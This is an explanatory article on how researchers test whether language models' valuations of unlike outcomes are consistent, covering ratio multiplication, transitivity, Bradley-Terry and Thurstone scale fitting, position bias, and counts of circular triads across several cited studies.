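# How consistently language models weigh different kinds of harm and benefit

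## What it means to value unlike outcomes consistently

People sometimes ask language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, to judge how good or bad an outcome is. This judgement is called a valuation, and it can be made relative to another outcome or in a unit such as money. The outcomes often have little in common. For example, a council that cannot pay for everything might ask whether losing a wetland or losing a clinic would be worse, and by how much. There is no standard answer to look up, but researchers can still check whether a model's answers agree with one another.

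Models already make such comparisons as judges, when they score what people have written or done. *How Green Is Your Manifesto?* (2026) used a panel of three models to rate party manifestos for the 2024 European elections, sentence by sentence, on two environmental dimensions. They also do so as advisers. *Social Policy of Large Language Models* (2026) asked Claude, GPT-4o, DeepSeek and Grok to divide a hypothetical social budget among twelve areas of spending, for Spain and for Germany. Any such division implies how much each area matters relative to the others.

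Officials use models for real decisions too. The city manager of Kingsland, Georgia, a city of about 20,000, used ChatGPT to write laws and policies, according to Transformer's *Rewrite this as a new ordinance* (2026). Newhouse (2026), in *AI's growing role in rulemaking raises new transparency questions*, reports mounting concern that AI could make US federal agencies' rulemaking decisions harder to explain and defend. Most of this work looks more like writing than weighing outcomes, though even a first draft gives some effects more space than others. *The CRAFT principles for the responsible use of large language models* (2026) describes drafting as perhaps what models currently do best in policymaking.

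When a model acts as an agent instead of an adviser, it can make choices without stating how it values the outcomes. Helzner (2026), in *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization*, had GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet sort insurance claims. Which claim a model passes on depends on how bad each possible mistake would be, even if nobody asks the model to say how bad.

### Three demands on a set of answers

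Suppose a model answers that draining a certain wetland is 4 times as bad as closing a clinic, that closing the clinic is 3 times as bad as demolishing a historic theatre, and that draining the wetland is 5 times as bad as demolishing the theatre. Each answer sounds reasonable on its own, but the first two imply that draining the wetland is 12 times as bad as demolishing the theatre, not 5.

The difference can change a decision. Suppose a flood scheme would save the wetland but mean losing eight such theatres, and assume that losing eight is eight times as bad as losing one. The scheme is worthwhile if losing the wetland is as bad as losing 12 theatres, but not if it is as bad as losing 5. The same model gives both ratios, so the council's choice depends on which question someone asks it.

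A consistent model should give the same answer each time it is asked the same question. In *AutoMARS*, Quan (2026) tested this on a system that compares counties in Georgia by the risk to their supply chains. Quan ran each of three comparisons 20 times, then 20 more times with the counties in reverse order. The model picked the same county as riskier in nearly every run. Swapping the order checks for position bias, a tendency to pick an option because it comes first or second. *Greener Than Humans?* (2026), a survey of environmental attitudes in models, dropped three small or mid-sized models because their answers depended on the order of the options.

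Steady answers may still not form an order, though. Quan's three pairs had no county in common, so the runs could not have shown whether the model's choices contradict each other across pairs. Checking for such contradictions requires at least three outcomes and a rule called transitivity. If the wetland is worse to lose than the clinic, and the clinic is worse to lose than the theatre, then the wetland must be worse to lose than the theatre. A set of choices that breaks this rule contains a loop, and a loop of three is called a circular triad. A user cannot learn from such a loop which loss is worst, because for each loss the model ranked another as worse. The example has no loop, since every pair fits the same order from worst to least bad, which is wetland, clinic, theatre.

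What the example violates is the demand that ratios multiply correctly. Write v for how bad an outcome is. If each outcome has a single number v, then

v(wetland)/v(clinic) × v(clinic)/v(theatre) = v(wetland)/v(theatre),

because the clinic cancels. No choice of three numbers produces the answers 4, 3 and 5. The converse holds as well: if the ratios in a set multiply correctly throughout, one can give the theatre the value 1 and read off a value for everything else, so the answers amount to a single scale. Ratios that multiply correctly also rule out loops. Going once round a loop would mean multiplying three numbers larger than 1 and getting back to exactly 1.

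A model could answer 4, 3 and 5 in every one of a thousand runs and still contradict itself each time, because 4 times 3 is 12, not 5. The contradiction doesn't show which answer is mistaken. Changing the 5 to 12 would fix it, but so would changing the 3 to 1.25 or the 4 to about 1.67. The gap is a factor of 2.4 in each case, and several measures add up such gaps over many outcomes.

### Order and amount

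An ordinal judgement gives only an order: the wetland is worse to lose than the clinic. A cardinal judgement also gives an amount. Transitivity is a demand on the order alone, and a model can meet it while its amounts are badly off, as in the example. Which kind of judgement comes out depends partly on how one asks:

- A forced choice requires the model to pick one of two outcomes, with no tie allowed.
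- A rating places each outcome by itself on a fixed scale, say from 0 to 10.
- A ratio judgement is a number for how many times better or worse one outcome is than another.
- Willingness to pay is the largest sum that the model says should be given up for an outcome.

These measures do not easily convert into one another. A rating of 8 for the wetland and 2 for the theatre does not mean that losing the wetland is four times as bad as losing the theatre, any more than 20 degrees Celsius is twice as warm as 10. A forced choice shows which outcome is preferred but not by how much, although a statistical method such as the Bradley-Terry model, which gives each outcome one number, can estimate amounts from many choices.

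Rankings tend to be more robust than exact scores. *Limited Marginal Benefit of Reasoning-Heavy LLM Deployment in ESG Narrative Scoring* (2026) had four models score the sustainability reporting of Japanese listed firms from 1 to 5. On how specific the firms' targets were, the models' rankings correlated at 0.73, where 1 would mean the same order. Their agreement on the scores was only 0.36, on a measure where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The models often put the firms in the same order while one of them scored a point higher. Because this compares different models, it does not show that any one of them contradicted itself.

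People show a similar pattern, and in their case there is evidence of self-contradiction. In *Valuing research works by eliciting comparisons from EA researchers*, NunoSempere (2022) asked six researchers from effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, to compare 15 pieces of research. The pieces ranged from a comment on an internet forum to Claude Shannon's founding paper on information theory. Each researcher compared the pieces in pairs, stating how many times as valuable one was as the other. Their orderings were fairly similar, but their ratios were not. One researcher valued a document at 2 times a second, the second at 100 times a third, and the third at 2 times a fourth. Those ratios imply that the first was worth 400 times as much as the fourth, but when asked to compare the two directly, he answered 33.

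Another participant took care to be consistent and mostly was, yet one of his comparisons came to 10 by one route and 50,000 by another. The researchers spent only an hour or two each, and NunoSempere expects more time would have helped. The experiment could not have found any loops, because the way the software sorted the documents ruled them out. Still, a respected researcher gave answers of 400 and 33, a factor of 12 apart, which makes the model's 12 against 5 look less strange.

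### Testing without an answer key

Most tests of language models compare their answers with correct ones. Helzner distinguishes these from tests of whether a decision maker's choices cohere by some stated standard. His standard, taken from decision theory, is to choose the option with the highest expected value, given how likely the decision maker thinks each possible result is. He had no answer key for the insurance claims and saw no credible way to make one. Asking experts would have been expensive, and the key would have depended on which experts he asked. Scoring the choices by their outcomes would not have worked either, because a good decision can turn out badly through bad luck.

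An answer key is even harder to write for wetlands and clinics. An ecologist and a doctor would probably write different ones, and it is hard to see how to settle which is right. But if the losses belong on one scale, the answers 4, 3 and 5 are inconsistent, and at least one must be wrong whatever the right values are. Some philosophers argue that certain values are incommensurable, meaning that they share no common unit. On this view, a model that declines to give a ratio may not be making a mistake.

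Passing the test proves much less than failing it. A model that answers 1 to every question treats draining the wetland, demolishing the theatre and breaking a window as equally bad. Yet it gives the same answers each time, those answers contain no loop, and they multiply correctly, since 1 times 1 is 1. Another model might rate losing the theatre as 3 times as bad as losing the clinic, losing the clinic as 4 times as bad as losing the wetland, and losing the theatre as 12 times as bad as losing the wetland. The arithmetic is correct, but most people would question why the clinic ranks below the theatre. As Helzner points out, an agent can be fully consistent and disagree with the key, or match the key on one decision while its other choices break the standard. Consistency makes a set of values usable, but showing that the values are good requires a separate argument.

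### How people already compare unlike outcomes

Governments were comparing unlike outcomes, such as wetlands and clinics, long before language models existed. They usually use cost-benefit analysis, which expresses a project's effects in money as far as possible and subtracts the costs from the benefits. According to *Valuing the Environment for Decisionmaking*, in *Issues in Science and Technology*, measuring value in money rests on two premises. The first is that the amount a person would pay for something measures how much better off it makes them. The second is that the link between payment and well-being is comparable from one person to the next. The second premise is easy to challenge because rich people can pay more.

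*The Green Book* (2026), the UK government's guidance on appraising public projects, bases the value of an outcome on market prices where they exist. Where they don't, officials can look at what people do, such as how much more they pay for a house near a park. If there is no good data of that sort, officials can ask people what they would pay, but this is a fallback because survey answers are often biased or inconsistent.

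Lawton, Philips and colleagues (2024), in *Cultural and Heritage Capital*, surveyed 1,110 Londoners about maintaining two theatres, the historic Old Vic and the modern Young Vic. Theatregoers chose between states of repair at different ticket prices, and their choices did not respond to price as economic theory predicts. The researchers advised against using the findings in business cases.

Even with reliable prices, officials following the UK government's Green Book may not choose between the wetland, the clinic and the theatre solely by their ratios of benefits to costs. They may use those ratios to compare options for meeting the same objective, but not proposals with different objectives. Alongside the total, they must also show any effects that nobody can price.

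Biodiversity is especially hard to price. Under the UK government's *ENCA guidance* on valuing nature, officials should count a loss at no less than the cost of replacing or offsetting it, for example by restoring habitat. Groom, Lowe and colleagues (2026), in *Bringing the economics of biodiversity into policy and decision-making*, propose a shadow price, which is a price used in appraisal where no market sets one. A government first chooses a measure of biodiversity and a target for it. Analysts then rank possible improvements from lowest to highest cost per unit, and the cost of the last unit needed to reach the target becomes the price. Several countries already price carbon in much this way, and the UK Treasury is considering the proposal.

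One illustration of shadow pricing uses the average chance of survival of threatened species across the European Economic Area, currently 0.75. A project that turns pristine forest into a plantation lowers that average by 0.0017 of a percentage point. If the target is to keep the average at 0.75, the damage costs less than €10,000. The same damage costs €2.6 million if the target is 0.80 and €69.5 million if it is 0.90. Under other plausible assumptions about how survival responds to habitat, the €69.5 million figure ranges from about €13 million to €615 million. A shadow price can make decisions in different departments consistent with each other and with an agreed target, but the target has to be chosen separately.

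The Quantified Uncertainty Research Institute (QURI), the group behind the experiment with the six researchers, proposes comparing outcomes without converting them all to one unit. Its relative value method uses a table in which each cell gives the value of the row's item divided by the value of the column's item, as a range to show uncertainty. One example compares $1, $5, a 0.001% chance of death and a 0.005% chance of death. The $5 is worth 4.8 to 5 times as much as the $1, and the larger risk is 4.9 to 5 times as bad as the smaller one. The smaller risk's equivalent in dollars is far less certain, perhaps anywhere from $10 to $100,000.

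Converting everything into dollars gives very wide, overlapping ranges for the two risks, and those ranges don't show that one risk is about five times the other. The table keeps that ratio. It still requires a clear account of what would happen otherwise, and a definition of value, which can change the ratios a great deal.

QURI suggests writing a short program instead of filling in every cell by hand. The program stores an uncertain value for each item and computes each cell by division, keeping track of which uncertainties the items share. The ratios in such a table always multiply correctly, so it cannot contain 4, 3 and 5. QURI also suggests that language models could help write these programs or do all of the work. If a model instead answers one cell at a time, nothing guarantees that its answers will fit a single scale.

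## Turning pairwise choices into one scale

To build a scale of values from a language model, researchers usually ask which of two outcomes it prefers rather than asking it for ratios. They repeat the question for many pairs, then find the set of numbers, one per outcome, that best accounts for the answers. The model can answer each question with a single letter, and the method works even if some answers contradict each other. *How AI Systems Think About Education* (2026), which applies the method to educational theory, traces it to Thurstone in 1927 and to Bradley and Terry in 1952.

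Much recent work builds on *Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, 2025), which applied the procedure to 23 models and 500 outcomes and calls the resulting numbers utilities. Here and below, saying that a model "prefers" an outcome only describes the model's choices.

### Collecting the choices

The researchers first write each outcome as a short sentence. The 500 outcomes in *Utility Engineering* include receiving a kayak, a 10% fall in global poverty and an asteroid impact that devastates the Earth. The sentences don't describe the rest of the world, so a model that believes cancer has already been cured may place little value on the outcome "cancer has been cured", as Mazeika and colleagues point out.

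Researchers next choose which pairs to ask about. Asking about all 124,750 possible pairs of 500 outcomes is expensive, so Mazeika and colleagues asked about 8,965, or 7%. They started with random pairs, two for each outcome, and fitted a rough scale. They then added pairs in batches of 500, favouring outcomes that had similar scores and had appeared in few comparisons. Comparing outcomes with very different scores, such as a coffee mug and an asteroid impact, would teach them very little. With fewer items, researchers can ask about every pair. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, used sets of 50 items and asked about all 1,225 pairs in each set.

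Mazeika and colleagues describe two outcomes, ask the model "Which implied state of the world would you prefer?" and tell it to answer only "A" or "B". They present each pair in both orders to account for position bias.

This bias can be large. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) examined 27 runs in which a model chose between two texts. In one run GPT-3.5 chose the second text nine times in ten, and in another Llama 3.1 70B chose the first 92% of the time. In the median run, the order of the texts determined the choice for 40% of the items.

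The direction of the bias can also vary, even within one model. *Swap, Replicate, Read the Mass* (2026) used pairs of sentences, one of which expressed a stereotype. With reasoning switched off, one model chose the stereotypical sentence 35% of the time when it came first and 94% of the time when it came second. Someone who tried only one order would have concluded either that the model avoids stereotypes or that it nearly always favours them. The average of the two orders, 65%, suggests a moderate preference for them. With reasoning switched on, the same model tended to choose whichever sentence came first.

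If a model always answers "A", averaging over both orders gives each outcome 50%, as if the model were indifferent. Mazeika and colleagues argue that this reading is usually right. When they offered GPT-4o a choice between $3,000 and a car, it answered "A" in both orders. With $10,000 it chose the money in both orders, and with $1,000 it chose the car in both. So the habit of answering "A" appeared only when the two options were close in value. Across many models, scales fitted to the averaged answers also predicted other choices better than scales fitted to one order. Still, a model that scores 50% may have a preference that is too weak to overcome the habit.

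Models sometimes refuse to choose, especially in hard ethical cases. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Values Dashboard* drops refusals when it ranks people, companies and countries by the choices of models such as Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. This is simple, but if a model mostly refuses the hardest pairs, its scale will be based mainly on the easier ones. Chawla and colleagues note that a reluctant model may say it is picking at random, so they assume that some fraction α of the answers are coin flips. If α is 0.2, an outcome that would otherwise win 90% of the time wins 82% of the time (half of the coin flips plus 90% of the rest).

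The last step before fitting is to turn repeated answers into a win rate. Language models choose their words partly at random, so they can answer the same question differently each time. Mazeika and colleagues therefore asked about each pair ten times in each order. If a model picks one outcome in 15 of the 20 answers, its win rate is 75%, with a standard error of about 10 percentage points. But each outcome appeared in about 36 pairs on average, and they found that collecting more answers per pair barely changed the scale.

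### Fitting the scale

The Bradley-Terry model gives each outcome a positive number, its strength. If outcomes A and B have strengths a and b, then

P(A beats B) = a / (a + b).

Suppose a language model is asked which of two losses is worse, and it picks a wetland over a clinic 75% of the time and the clinic over a theatre 75% of the time. Both rates are odds of 3 to 1, so they fit a scale on which the wetland has a strength of 9, the clinic 3 and the theatre 1. On this scale, the odds of picking the wetland over the theatre are 3 × 3 = 9 to 1, which gives a predicted rate of 9/(9 + 1) = 90%.

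Many papers use the logarithm of the strength, usually written θ, which turns the formula into

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ_A − θ_B)).

In this form, the wetland scores 1.1 above the clinic, and the clinic scores 1.1 above the theatre. Predictions depend only on the differences between scores, so adding 5 to every score would leave them unchanged. The zero point is therefore arbitrary, and researchers have to fix it by convention. *Alternative Strategies for Active Learning with Bayesian Bradley Terry Model* (2026), for example, makes the scores sum to zero.

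With hundreds of outcomes, no set of strengths will match every win rate exactly, so a computer searches for the strengths that make the observed answers most probable. This method, called maximum likelihood, typically assumes that all the comparisons are independent, as *Measuring Scalar Constructs in Social Science with LLMs* (2025) notes. If a quirk of wording pushes all 20 answers about a pair in the same direction, that assumption fails, and the scale will look more certain than it is.

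Mazeika and colleagues used Thurstone's model instead. It treats the value of an outcome as something that varies from one occasion to the next, following a bell curve with mean μ and spread σ. On each occasion the outcome with the higher value wins, so

P(A beats B) = Φ( (μ_A − μ_B) / √(σ_A² + σ_B²) ),

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. *Optimal Pairwise Comparison Procedures for Subjective Evaluation* (2025) presents both formulas as cases of the same general family of models, and they often give similar answers. If all the spreads are equal, Thurstone's model predicts that the wetland beats the theatre 91% of the time, against 90% under Bradley-Terry.

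The spreads don't have to be equal, though. Mazeika and colleagues estimated a separate one for each outcome, which made 1,000 numbers in all. Unequal spreads can change the predictions a good deal. Given the same two win rates of 75%, the wetland should beat the theatre 98% of the time if the clinic's spread is twice as large as each of the other two, but only 86% if it is half as large.

Suppose that the wetland beats the theatre only 60% of the time. The wetland still wins more often than not, so the order holds and there is no loop, but 60% is too low for either statistical model. Bradley-Terry predicts 90%, and Thurstone's model predicts at least 75%, whatever the spreads. With 20 answers per pair, chance alone would produce a misfit with Bradley-Terry this large about 3% of the time. With 200 answers per pair, it almost never would, and the likelier explanation would be that no single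 scale lies behind the three choices. For instance, the language model's choices might depend on health when the clinic is one of the options and on beauty when it is not.

### Predicting choices left out of the fit

A scale with 1,000 adjustable numbers can fit some of its data by luck. Researchers check for this by holding some choices out of the fit and testing whether the scale predicts them. For GPT-4o, Mazeika and colleagues' scale predicted the preferred outcome in 92.0% of held-out pairs. When they ran the same procedure on a simulated respondent that answered "A" or "B" at random, the scale predicted 50.3% of held-out choices.

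They also found that accuracy rose with a model's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, with a correlation of 0.76 across models. Circular triads became rarer too. The paper puts their probability below 1% for the largest models, although its figure for GPT-4o works out at about 2.5%. The researchers then trained simple linear predictors to estimate the utilities from the models' internal activity. These did little better than chance on small models but nearly as well as the fitted scale on large ones. Later work tests Mazeika and colleagues' conclusion that value systems emerge in language models and become more coherent as models grow larger and more capable.

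There is substantial evidence that larger models' pairwise choices fit a single scale. Steadier answers alone would not explain this, because a model that gave fixed answers with no consistent ranking behind them would still be hard to predict on new pairs.

The accuracy figure is lenient, however, because it counts only whether the scale predicts the right winner. In the wetland example, a prediction of 90% would count as correct even if the true rate were 60%. Random pairs from such a varied list also include many easy ones, like the mug and the asteroid. High accuracy is therefore better evidence for the rough order of outcomes than for the exact distances between them.

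Later studies have found both high and low accuracy. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) fitted 28 scales, one for each combination of model and subject area, and each predicted more than 85% of choices correctly. It then used the scales to choose prizes for an imaginary competition. Each model produced work for the competition, whose sponsor would fund either an outcome the model ranked high or one it ranked low. The paper reports a gap between the fitted utilities and what the models did, so a scale that predicts choices well may not predict effort.

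On the AI Alignment Forum, a researcher who signs as Tim fitted Bradley-Terry scales to data that Zhang and colleagues published in 2025. They had put 43,960 chat questions to various models, each setting two of 3,302 values against each other, such as "legal justice" and "experience sharing". An automated grader scored how strongly each reply expressed each of the two values. Tim fitted each model's scale 50 times, each time on a random 90% of the data, and tested it on the other 10%.

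| Model | Held-out choices predicted correctly |
|---|---|
| Grok-4 | 88.1% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 85.6% |
| GPT-4o | 63.9% |
| o3 | 62.6% |
| o4-mini | 62.4% |

GPT-4o scores 92% in one study and 64% in the other, and several differences between the tasks could explain the gap. Mazeika and colleagues asked for a direct choice between two described outcomes, and asked 20 times. In Tim's data, a grader that may make mistakes infers each choice from a single free reply, and each value appears in only about 27 questions on average. Some of the value labels are also vague. A low score could mean that a model's priorities change with the situation or that the measurement is noisy, and this test can't distinguish between these explanations.

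Noise of this kind would affect every model, but Grok-4 still reached 88%, so the differences between models probably come from the models themselves. Tim also tested the scales of four models, all with fairly predictable choices, by having an automated auditor probe 20 pairs of values in longer conversations. The scales predicted which value the model would favor better than chance, but less reliably for GPT-4.1-mini than for the other three.

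### Loops vanish into the fit

A fitted scale is always transitive because numbers form an order. If the choices contain a loop, the fit cannot reproduce it, and the loop shows up only as a gap between the predicted and observed win rates. The table shows Bradley-Terry fits to four sets of choices. Each cell gives the win rates for wetland over clinic, clinic over theatre, and wetland over theatre, in that order.

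| Kind of choices | Observed | Predicted by the fit |
|---|---|---|
| Consistent | 75%, 75%, 90% | 75%, 75%, 90% |
| Ordered, but amounts don't fit | 75%, 75%, 60% | 62%, 62%, 73% |
| Loop | 75%, 75%, 25% | 50%, 50%, 50% |
| Coin flips | 50%, 50%, 50% | 50%, 50%, 50% |

In the second row, every prediction is off by 13 points. In the third, the model has clear preferences that run in a circle, but the fit gives all three losses the same strength, just as it would for a model that chooses at random. Readers can't tell these two models apart from the published scale alone. To detect loops, researchers have to go back to the choices and either count circular triads or measure how poorly the scale fits them.

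Chawla and colleagues measured how far the choices departed from a single scale using strong stochastic transitivity. If A beats B and B beats C at least half the time, this condition requires A to beat C at least as often as the larger of those two rates. For example, if A beats B 75% of the time, B beats C 75%, and A beats C only 60%, the shortfall is 15 points. They averaged the shortfalls over all triples and compared the result with what a single noisy scale would produce by chance.

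They ran this test on seven models with openly available weights and four kinds of question: which joke is funnier, which person a runaway car should hit, which city has more people, and which isotope has the longer half-life. In nearly every combination of model and question, the shortfall was too large for the choices to fit a single scale. It was still too large when they looked at one wording and one order at a time, so position bias was not the cause. In one example, GPT-OSS 20B's choices formed a loop. It chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but strongly preferred to sacrifice the old woman rather than the athlete.

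This result counts against Bradley-Terry more clearly than against the model that Mazeika and colleagues used. Strong stochastic transitivity must hold if the noise is the same for every outcome, but Thurstone's model with unequal spreads can violate it. For example, if A's spread is twice that of B and C, A beats B 55% of the time, and B beats C 90% of the time, the model predicts that A beats C only 83% of the time. No choice of spreads can produce a true loop, though, because the means still form an order.

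Chawla and colleagues suggest that a model's choices may come from several rankings, each consistent by itself. For example, a model might use three rankings equally often: wetland, clinic, theatre; clinic, theatre, wetland; and theatre, wetland, clinic. The wetland would then beat the clinic, the clinic would beat the theatre, and the theatre would beat the wetland, each two times in three. The combined choices form a loop even though no single ranking contains one. Voting theorists have long known of the same effect among voters.

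To test the idea, the researchers held out a fifth of the pairs at a time and compared how well a single scale and a mixture of up to five scales predicted the held-out win rates. The mixture did as well or better in most cases. It helped most with the runaway car and the half-lives, and little or not at all with jokes and city populations. But the different orders do not necessarily represent different values. DeepSeek-R1 14B placed Denver, the 19th largest US city, third in two of its orders and 41st in the main one, which looks more like confusion about a fact. The researchers have not yet checked the orders against the models' reasoning or internal activity, and they acknowledge that errors correlated across comparisons could produce a similar pattern.

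Their evidence on whether coherence rises with scale is mixed. A single order was enough to describe Gemma 4 31B's choices about the runaway car, while those of the older and smaller Gemma 3 12B required about two. For choices about jokes, Gemma 4 31B's required about three orders and Gemma 3 12B's only one.

### What the distances mean

Strengths of 9 for losing the wetland and 1 for losing the theatre mean that the model is nine times as likely to pick the wetland as the theatre when asked which loss is worse. They don't mean that losing the wetland is nine times as bad, because a strength measures how reliably a model chooses one outcome over another, not how much the outcomes differ. A model that always prefers $101 to $100 gives the larger sum a win rate of 100%, though the two differ by only 1%. Another model might choose each of two very different disasters half the time, even if one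 is far worse.

Bradley-Terry relies on a model's hesitation and inconsistency to keep the distances on the scale finite. If a model never hesitates or contradicts itself, all its win rates are 0% or 100%, and there is no finite solution because widening the gaps always improves the fit a little. Software can prevent this by penalising large numbers, but the size of the penalty then helps determine the distances.

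For its dashboard, the Center for AI Safety asks each question only once in each order and converts the strengths to Elo ratings, the system used in chess. A gap of 400 points means the odds are 10 to 1 that the model picks the higher-rated option, and a win rate of 75% corresponds to a gap of 191 points. A 400-point gap between two countries does not show that the model values the first ten times as much.

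The distances on the scale may still carry some information about how much outcomes differ in value. If a model chooses less consistently when two outcomes are closer in value, a small gap on the scale reflects a small difference. Mazeika and colleagues tested models on lotteries, such as a 50% chance of $100 and a 50% chance of nothing, and compared the utility of each lottery with the probability-weighted average utility of its prizes. There would be no reason to expect these two values to match if the scale captured only the order of outcomes. The match was closer in more capable models, with a correlation of −0.87 between the error and the MMLU score. However, even a perfect match would leave the zero point arbitrary, so the scale could show that one gap is twice as large as another, but not that one outcome is twice as bad as another.

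Another way to get at amounts is to vary them. Mazeika and colleagues calculated exchange rates, meaning how many units of one good a model treats as worth one unit of another. They treat "N units of X" as a separate outcome for each of several values of N, find the utility of each in the usual way, and fit the curve

U_X(N) = a_X ln(N) + b_X,

where a_X and b_X are constants for the good X. To find how much of a good Y is worth as much as N_X units of X, one sets the two utilities equal and solves:

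ln(N_Y) = (a_X ln(N_X) + b_X − b_Y) / a_Y.

This partly avoids the problem with distances. Equal utility means that each of two outcomes should be chosen half the time when they are compared, whether or not the rest of the scale measures amounts.

The logarithmic curve, in which the utility of N units is a ln N + b, assumes that each doubling adds the same utility, so going from 1 clinic to 2 counts for as much as going from 100 to 200. The exchange rate can also depend on the amount. Suppose a is 1 and b is 2 for new clinics, and a is 0.5 and b is 1 for hectares of restored wetland. One clinic is then worth 7.4 hectares, but ten clinics are worth 739, or about 74 each. The rate is constant only if a is the same for both goods. Mazeika and colleagues combine comparisons in both directions into one rate for each pair of goods, which can hide this variation.

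They report that the curve often fits very well, and they exclude any good for which the mean squared error exceeds 0.05. The published rates therefore come from the cases where the model behaved most regularly. Each amount starts as a separate outcome, so the procedure does not force 20 clinics to score higher than 10. A ladder test checks whether larger amounts do score higher by asking about rising amounts of a single good. The best-known exchange rates, between the lives of people from different countries, are disputed because they depend on how the question is worded.

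## Measuring how far the judgements contradict each other

Fitting a model's answers to a single scale hides loops, such as preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A, so researchers look for contradictions in the answers themselves. The kinds they can find depend on how they asked the questions. Forced choices can form loops, and scores can disagree with choices. Ratio judgements can fail to multiply correctly, as when a model judges A twice as bad as B and B three times as bad as C, but doesn't judge A six times as bad as C. Every measure of these contradictions misses some of them, and its results are hard to interpret without knowing what random answers would have scored.

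### Counting circular triads

Suppose a model chooses the worse loss in every possible pair from a list of five: a wetland, a clinic, a theatre, a library and a playground. Nine of its ten choices fit the order of the list, which runs from worst to least bad. The tenth choice treats losing the playground as worse than losing the clinic, which creates two circular triads. In one, losing the clinic is worse than losing the theatre, losing the theatre is worse than losing the playground, and losing the playground is worse than losing the clinic. The other has the library in place of the theatre.

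For longer lists there is a formula. If there are n outcomes and the model picks each one s times, the number of circular triads is

T = n(n − 1)(n − 2)/6 − Σ s(s − 1)/2.

The first term counts all the sets of three. The sum subtracted from it counts the sets without a loop, because only those sets have an outcome that beats both of the others, and each has exactly one. An outcome with s wins does this in s(s − 1)/2 sets. In the example, the wins are 4, 2, 2, 1 and 1, so there are 10 − (6 + 1 + 1) = 2 loops.

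If the model has compared every pair, longer loops don't need to be counted separately. *Transitivity in Inhomogeneous Random Tournaments* (2026) explains that every loop in a complete set of choices contains a loop of three, which is why the statisticians Kendall and Smith proposed counting these triads. For example, suppose A beats B, B beats C, C beats D and D beats A. If C beats A, then A, B and C form a loop, and if A beats C, then A, C and D do. When some pairs are missing, a loop of four may not contain a loop of three, so counting triads can miss it.

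Kendall's coefficient of consistence, written ζ, compares the count with the largest number of circular triads possible:

ζ = 1 − T/T_max,

where T_max is (n³ − n)/24 if n is odd and (n³ − 4n)/24 if n is even. A model without loops scores 1, and one with as many loops as possible scores 0. With five outcomes T_max is 5, so the example scores 1 − 2/5 = 0.6.

A respondent that chooses at random can answer the three comparisons in a triad in eight equally likely ways. Two of these form a loop, so on average a quarter of its triads are circular. Its average ζ is 3/(n + 1) for odd n and 3/(n + 2) for even n, which comes to 0.75 for three outcomes, 0.5 for five and 0.09 for thirty. With five outcomes, 47% of the time it has two circular triads or fewer, which gives a ζ of at least 0.6. A ζ of 0.6 is therefore hardly better than guessing for five outcomes, though it would be impressive for thirty.

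The coefficient also depends on where in the order a slip occurs. If the playground had beaten the wetland instead of the clinic, there would be three loops and ζ would be 0.4. If the only slip had been the theatre beating the clinic, its neighbour in the order, there would be no loop, only a slightly different order. Because each choice counts only as a win or a loss, a loop of nearly even choices lowers the coefficient as much as a loop of firm preferences.

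### Whether longer lists contain fewer loops

*Can LLMs Rank?* (Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues, 2026) applied the coefficient to decisions about who should get help first. One set of records covered 1,584 households that had sought homelessness services in St. Louis, divided into single adults, families and young people. Another covered 500 patients at a Boston emergency department. Three small open models, versions of Llama, DeepSeek and Qwen with 7 or 8 billion parameters, judged which of two households was more vulnerable or which of two patients to see first.

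Each model judged 40% of the pairs, because comparing all of them would have been expensive. All three comparisons are therefore available for 6.4% (0.4³) of the triads, which is still more than 300,000 in the smallest group. ζ ranged from 0.79 to 0.93, which means that roughly 2% to 5% of triads were circular, compared with 25% for random answers.

In theory, longer lists have a smaller share of circular triads. In a Bradley-Terry model with equally spaced scores, where each outcome beats the next one down 75% of the time, three neighbouring outcomes form a circular triad about 11% of the time. Three outcomes that are each five places from the next do so only about once in 30,000 times. Almost all circular triads therefore come from outcomes that are close together in the ranking. Doubling the length of the list roughly doubles the number of these close groups but multiplies the total number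 of triads by about eight, so the circular share falls roughly as 1/n², where n is the number of outcomes.

Pokharel and colleagues found that the share of circular triads stayed about the same whether they looked at a tenth of the cases or all of them. Because the share did not fall, they conclude that the models' errors do not follow the Bradley-Terry pattern.

Their method can't support that conclusion, because they made the shorter lists by drawing cases at random from the full one. A random triad from a random part of a list is a random triad from the whole list, so the average share of loops has to stay the same whatever the errors are like. The theory also assumes that each new outcome extends the list beyond its current ends, but adding more households from the same city mostly fills the gaps between existing ones. Households next to each other on the list then become harder to tell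 apart, so the share of loops can stay level even if the Bradley-Terry model is exactly right.

The flat rate still helps someone planning to rank hundreds of cases. They can first compare every pair among 30 of them, which takes 435 questions, to get a fair estimate of how often the model's choices will form loops. If that rate is high, asking about more pairs will not lower it.

Having fewer loops did not make a model's rankings more repeatable. Pokharel and colleagues built two rankings from separate samples of each model's choices and measured their agreement with Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for no more agreement than chance. Among model families, Qwen had the lowest ζ, 0.79, but the highest agreement, 0.93. Llama had a ζ of 0.87 and an agreement of 0.88. In principle, a respondent that made up a new order for each run and stuck to it throughout would always have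 a ζ of 1, yet its rankings from different runs would agree only by chance.

### The fewest choices to reverse

Another way to measure loops is to ask how many choices would have to change to remove all of them. In the example with five losses the answer is one, the choice of the playground over the clinic. Mathematicians call the smallest set of such choices the minimum feedback arc set. Its size is

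F = the smallest number of choices that go against any single order of the outcomes,

and researchers usually give it as a share of all choices, here 1 in 10. If the playground had beaten the wetland instead, the number of triads would rise from two to three, but F would still be 1. So F is a better count of slips, though it gives a reversal between the best and worst outcomes the same weight as one between two outcomes only two places apart.

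F is also hard to compute. Thirty outcomes have about 10³² possible orders, so for long lists researchers use a shortcut. It finds a good order but not always the best one, so the published share may be somewhat too high.

In *Bouba Beats Kiki, and Other Regularities in the Subjective Preferences of LLMs*, Blumer, Kumar and colleagues (2026) used this measure on models' preferences between pairs of numbers, baby names or fictional cities, where there is no right answer. They worded the question in 50 ways and asked about every pair in both orders. When they took the majority choice across all 50 wordings for each pair, 17% of the choices between numbers contradicted the best ranking they found, compared with 9% for cities and 7% for names.

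The share varied far more between individual wordings. For numbers, it was one third when the question was "Which of the two numbers do you personally fancy?" and 0.2% when the question was which number the model "would put first". For names, it ranged from 10% to 28%, except with one wording that led the model to choose almost entirely by alphabetical order.

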